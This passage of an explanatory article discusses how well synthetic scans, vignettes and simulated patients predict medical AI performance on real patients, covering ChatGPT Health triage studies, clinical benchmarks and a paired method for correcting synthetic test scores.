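| Is there a nodule? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 versions | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| How large is it? | 0.98 | 4 of 4 versions | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| Which lobe is it in? | 0.80 | 0 of 4 versions | 0.298 | 0.484 |

A hospital that relied on synthetic scans would have chosen the right model for two of the tasks and a much weaker one for the third. To find out why, Tushar and Rubin examined pairs of synthetic slices that show the same nodule in two different patients. The models' accuracy varied more with the nodule than with the surrounding scan when they judged the nodule's presence or size, but more with the scan when they judged its lobe. This makes sense because size is a property of the nodule itself, while the lobe depends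 on the patient's anatomy. However, three tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

The high correlations are also easier to achieve than they look. Only two of the five models could judge size noticeably better than a program that always gives the same answer. In three of the four versions of the presence task, a model could do well by answering yes whenever it saw a marker. Without markers, the best model scored 0.653, where guessing would give 0.5, so all five models were poor at the task, although the synthetic scans correctly identified the best one.

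The synthetic nodules came from the same seven collections as the real test scans, which could have inflated the agreement between synthetic and real results. Tushar and Rubin therefore removed the synthetic nodules derived from one collection at a time and tested on that collection's real scans. The model that scored best on the synthetic scans still scored best on the real ones in 26 of 28 comparisons for presence, 19 of 28 for size and none of 28 for lobe.

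Synthetic scans may also show which patients a model gets wrong. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) examines models that estimate body composition. The body fat model's error correlated with the patient's body fat percentage at 0.482 on real images and 0.483 on synthetic ones, so a tester who had only the synthetic images would have found this pattern. Weaker patterns matched less well. The correlation between the muscle model's error and body fat percentage was 0.114 on real images and 0.012 on synthetic ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

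Both studies used images, and most of the anatomy in Tushar and Rubin's synthetic slices came from real patients. Much less of a chart comes from real patients when a language model writes it from a few facts, so these results may not carry over to tools that read text.

### Four vignettes and a rate of 52%

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public advice about symptoms. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 vignettes written by clinicians. Each vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

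ChatGPT Health chose a level of urgency below emergency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). All 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). But the Pulse headline *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* presents the result as a rate for emergencies in general.

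| Vignette | Responses below the emergency level |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The error rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis, so the overall rate depends on how many vignettes the team wrote about each. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no such errors in 128 responses. Including those responses would have made the overall rate 17% (33 of 192). Neither overall rate estimates the rate among users, because the team did not choose the emergencies in proportion to how often users have them.

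The study gives better evidence of a specific fault. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis support message in all 16 responses when the vignette contained only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. This is a fault regardless of how common such patients are, because normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

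In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues dispute the 52%. The original prompts told ChatGPT Health to answer with one letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format. In half of the formats, a language model had rewritten the vignette as a message from a patient, and a physician had checked that the facts and urgency stayed the same.

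| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies given a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The overall score barely changed, but the error rate on the four emergency vignettes tripled between the first format and the third. In every free-text error, two language models acting as judges had classed the recommendation as "within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the usual advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, so the judges had to choose between a level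 that was too slow and one that the model had recommended only under certain conditions.

An earlier experiment by the same team showed the opposite effect. On the team's own asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The effect of the format therefore depends on the case and the model, so a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

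Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health. They also acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The symptoms-only asthma case remained a problem in every format. Even with the original instructions, the six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 attempts.

Whether that is a fault depends on the reference answer. The patient had used his inhaler four times without relief but could still speak in full sentences. The three physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study considered this an emergency. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study, the physician who reviewed answers was a co-author and did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice.

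Tests of newer models have found lower rates of insufficiently urgent advice, but they used different cases from the earlier studies, so they do not show that the models have improved. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. With only 50 responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

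### Simulated users and real people

The two teams also disagree about what would happen with real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient, because controlled studies have found that people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask for what is missing. In their free-text tests, which ended before the patient could reply, 37% of answers contained a direct question and 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

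Neither team tested real users, so the vignette results can't show whether scores predict performance with real patients. An invented example shows how much users could affect the outcome. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice in 90% of cases when the user mentions the most important symptom and in 40% when the user does not. It would score 90% on vignettes that always include the symptom. If only 80% of real users mention it, the advice is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of cases. If 85% of the users who get the right advice follow it, that is 68% of all users.

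Researchers can measure this loss by giving the chatbot to members of the public. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses Ramaswamy and colleagues' study together with a randomised trial by Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) of language models as medical assistants for the general public. Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that the decisive test for patient-facing tools is how they perform in real triage, where he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage.

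Many developers use a language model to play the patient instead, as Verily did, but simulated users can behave differently from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares the two in general tests of AI agents, outside medicine. Their conversations had similar numbers of turns and words, but simulated users asked a question in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite phrases in 39.2%, compared with 19.9%. If simulated patients also ask questions about twice as often, they may draw out information that a real patient would not receive, and the chatbot will look more helpful than it is.

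Ma, Zhu and colleagues tested simulated readers of medical documents in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (October 2026). They recruited 99 people online and asked each to read three of four discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV as if they were the patient. For each summary, participants answered eight questions about its content, such as whether they knew their diagnosis, and two about how clear or difficult they found it. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the same questions while role-playing people who differed in age, sex, education and use of healthcare.

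For each question, the team measured how many steps separated the personas' most common answer from the people's. To see how much difference to expect by chance, they also split each group of people into random halves and compared the halves.

| Questions | Education | Models compared with people | Two halves of the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Below a college degree | 0.66–0.91 | 0.44 |
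| Content | College degree or higher | 0.59–0.88 | 0.36 |
| Clarity | Below a college degree | 1.13–1.63 | 0.38 |
| Clarity | College degree or higher | 0.75–1.25 | 0.65 |

The models predicted what people would find in a summary more accurately than how clear people would think it was. Their predictions about clarity were furthest off for less educated readers, whose views a hospital most needs when simplifying its discharge notes.

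The models' answers also showed less confusion than people's. For one long and difficult summary, 23% of people's answers about clarity were the third or fourth option, towards the unclear end of the scale, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose only the two most favourable options. All four models answered "I don't know" less often than people did. A developer who tested a discharge-note tool on these personas would therefore probably overestimate how well patients understand the notes.

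Some of the mismatch may come from the comparison group. The personas were 25, 45 or 65 years old, but only one of the 99 participants was 65 or over. The clarity results are also based on eight questions, two for each summary. And the participants were reading about someone else's illness, so even a perfect match with their answers would not show how real patients understand their own notes.

### Exam questions and real records

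Language models do much better on medical exams than on real clinical text. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best model scored as high as 92 on exams but 44.8% on BRIDGE, a benchmark of real clinical text. According to the article, this means the model could handle fewer than half of the clinical tasks.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) averages scores on 87 tasks in nine languages, including sorting patients by urgency, finding every mention of a symptom and assigning billing codes. Each task has its own measure of success. A model could score 44.8 by getting partial credit on every task, so the score is not the percentage of tasks it got right. The 47-point gap between the exam score and the *BRIDGE* score also does not measure the effect of real data alone, because choosing one of several answers in an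 exam is a very different task from listing all the drugs in a Norwegian hospital note.

Part of the gap depends on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to it, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top model without examples, improved from 44.8 to 53.4 on the same records. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score with examples, 55.5. These models are now old, and the benchmark's public leaderboard has since added others.

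Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested two versions of a task on the records of the same 2,400 real patients from MIMIC-IV. The patients had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis (a bowel disease) or an inflamed gallbladder. In one version, the model received all the relevant information at once, as in an exam. In the other, it started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans.

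| Model | Correct with all information | Correct when it had to request information |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

The models scored 11 to 13 points lower even though the patients and diagnoses were identical. A test using synthetic vignettes that present every finding at once would miss this drop, however realistic the patients. In a comparison on a sample of 80 patients, with all the information provided, four hospital doctors' average score was also 16 to 25 points higher than the scores of the five models.

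Those results are now out of date. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu et al., 2026) tested newer systems, which again had to request information, on 546 emergency admissions from the same hospital, with 12 possible diseases. Agents made the right diagnosis in 86.1% of cases when running on GPT-OSS-120B, 89.9% on GLM-5 and 91.7% on Claude Sonnet 5. The team's own system, Decision2Care, which assigns a probability to every option instead of writing out its reasoning, reached 86.5% in a median of 2.2 seconds. In an earlier study, four physicians had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 patients from the benchmark that supplied most of the 546 admissions. With the same mix of diseases as those patients, Decision2Care would have scored 84.6%.

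Scores on real records also depend on the case mix. More than a quarter of the 546 patients had appendicitis, which all four systems diagnosed correctly at least 98% of the time. The systems diagnosed pneumonia correctly in 37.1% to 53.3% of cases. If each of the 12 diseases counted equally, Claude Sonnet 5's score would fall from 91.7% to about 82%. The test also excluded patients with any other diagnosis, so none of these figures predicts accuracy across all emergency department patients.

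An agent working from these records could also see only the results of tests that the patient's doctors had chosen to order. With a new patient, the agent would have to choose the tests itself and deal with the results of unnecessary ones. Bao and colleagues therefore call for prospective trials, in which the system works on patients as they arrive.

Real cases, like synthetic ones, can be written by someone who already knows the diagnosis. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, explain that earlier benchmarks of this kind took the patient's history from discharge summaries, which doctors complete at the end of a stay. Bao and colleagues removed admissions whose history gave away the diagnosis, but subtler hints may remain. Given only the history, Decision2Care ranked the right disease first in 71.4% of runs.

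Schwethelm and colleagues have built a larger successor, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, by converting 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, largely with a language model. Doctors who checked samples found that 92.2% to 99.8% of the extracted items were correct, depending on the section, with the lowest accuracy for important test and scan results. At that rate, a case with 12 such results would have a 62% chance of containing at least one error, if errors occurred independently. Testers should therefore check a failure against the original note before attributing it to the tool.

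### Correcting a synthetic score with paired cases

A developer with many synthetic cases and a few real patients can combine them. She needs to make a synthetic version of each real patient so that she can measure how much easier or harder the synthetic versions are than the real cases.

Suppose a tool scores 88% on 2,000 synthetic cases. The developer also tests it on 200 real patients, where it scores 79%, and on synthetic versions of the same 200 patients, where it scores 86%. (All these numbers are invented.) The synthetic versions raised the score by 7 points, so she subtracts 7 points from the score on the large set:

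corrected score = 88% − (86% − 79%) = 81%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the tool is right about one version of a patient and wrong about the other.

| | Right on the real patient | Wrong on the real patient |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the synthetic version | 154 | 18 |
| Wrong on the synthetic version | 4 | 24 |

The 154 patients for whom both answers were right and the 24 for whom both were wrong do not contribute to the difference of 7 points. It comes from the other 22 pairs: (18 − 4) ÷ 200 = 7%. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, is

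√[(18 + 4) − (18 − 4)² ÷ 200] ÷ 200 = 2.3 points.

The score on the 2,000 synthetic cases has a standard error of 0.7 points. Combining this with the other standard error of 2.3 points gives √(2.3² + 0.7²), or about 2.4 points, compared with 2.9 points using the 200 real patients alone. The 95% interval therefore narrows from 73–85% to 76–86%.

This is a modest gain. Without synthetic cases, the developer would need about 287 real patients to reach the same precision, so making and running 2,200 synthetic cases saved her from testing 87 more. She should test more real patients if they are easy to obtain, but for a rare disease, it may take years of records to find another 87.

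The method can also make the estimate less precise. Suppose the scores are the same, but whether the tool is right on a synthetic version is unrelated to whether it is right on the real patient. The tool would then be right on only the synthetic version in about 36 pairs and on only the real patient in about 22, and the standard error would be 3.9 points. The developer would do better to ignore the synthetic cases and report the 79%.

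The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The 200 real patients are a random sample of the target population. If they all come from one hospital, the corrected score describes that hospital.
- The 2,000 synthetic cases have the same mix of patients as the target population, or the developer has reweighted them to match it.
- She made the 2,000 cases and the 200 versions in the same way. If she rewrote real notes for the pairs but generated the large set from population totals, the 7 points measure the effect of rewriting and say little about the large set.
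- The reference answers and scoring rules are the same for both versions of each patient.

The tool scored 88% on the large synthetic set and 86% on the synthetic versions of the 200 patients. The correction from 79% to 81% for real patients is based on the assumption that these 200 were, by chance, slightly harder cases than average. But the large set might instead contain too many easy cases, as synthetic populations often do. In that case, the uncorrected 79% is the more accurate estimate.

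A correction for one task may be wrong for another. Liu and colleagues had language models rephrase millions of hospital notes, then trained other models on the rephrased notes. These worked about as well as the originals for three prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital, but performance fell by 4–10% for assigning billing codes, which requires fine detail. A developer who measured the difference on predicting deaths would find almost none and so overestimate how well the notes support coding.

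She also needs a separate correction for each tool she compares. In Tushar and Rubin's test, scores on the synthetic scans were off by different amounts for the five models on the lobe task, so a common correction would have left the wrong model in first place. With 200 pairs, she can run both tools on all the cases and estimate the difference between them directly. She also needs separate corrections for different groups of patients, because an average correction of 7 points could consist of 2 points for patients with one illness and 20 for those with several.

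The 200 synthetic versions need the same protection as the records they came from, because each describes a single real person. If the records came from PhysioNet, its rules on derived data apply. The developer can publish the 2,000 cases if they passed a separate privacy check, while keeping the pairs in a secure environment. Readers can still check her calculation if she releases the four totals in the table.

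### What a regulator can accept

The three claims also help explain when a regulator can accept synthetic evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted the type 1 diabetes simulator as a way to find faults in dosing programs, but relied on human trials to measure how well the programs worked.

Symptom chatbots can reach the public without a comparable sequence of tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such tools may need safety evaluation before release, like medical devices. A regulator could use synthetic emergencies for part of that evaluation and reject a tool that repeatedly tells a simulated patient with obvious stroke symptoms to see a doctor next week. A pass would be much weaker evidence than a failure, because the test covers only the emergencies its designers thought of.

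Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend that testers report how the result changes with the wording of the case and the form of the answer, how often the judges disagree, and whether wrong answers are too cautious or not cautious enough. They also want chatbots to be allowed to ask questions and receive scripted replies. These steps would make a synthetic test harder to misread, and a manufacturer could take them before involving real patients.

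The paired correction would work well with the secure access that the British expert group favours, because a manufacturer and a regulator could both examine the real patients' data and the synthetic versions without publishing either. They should agree beforehand on how large a difference between the two sets of data is acceptable, which was not done in the Philips pilot.
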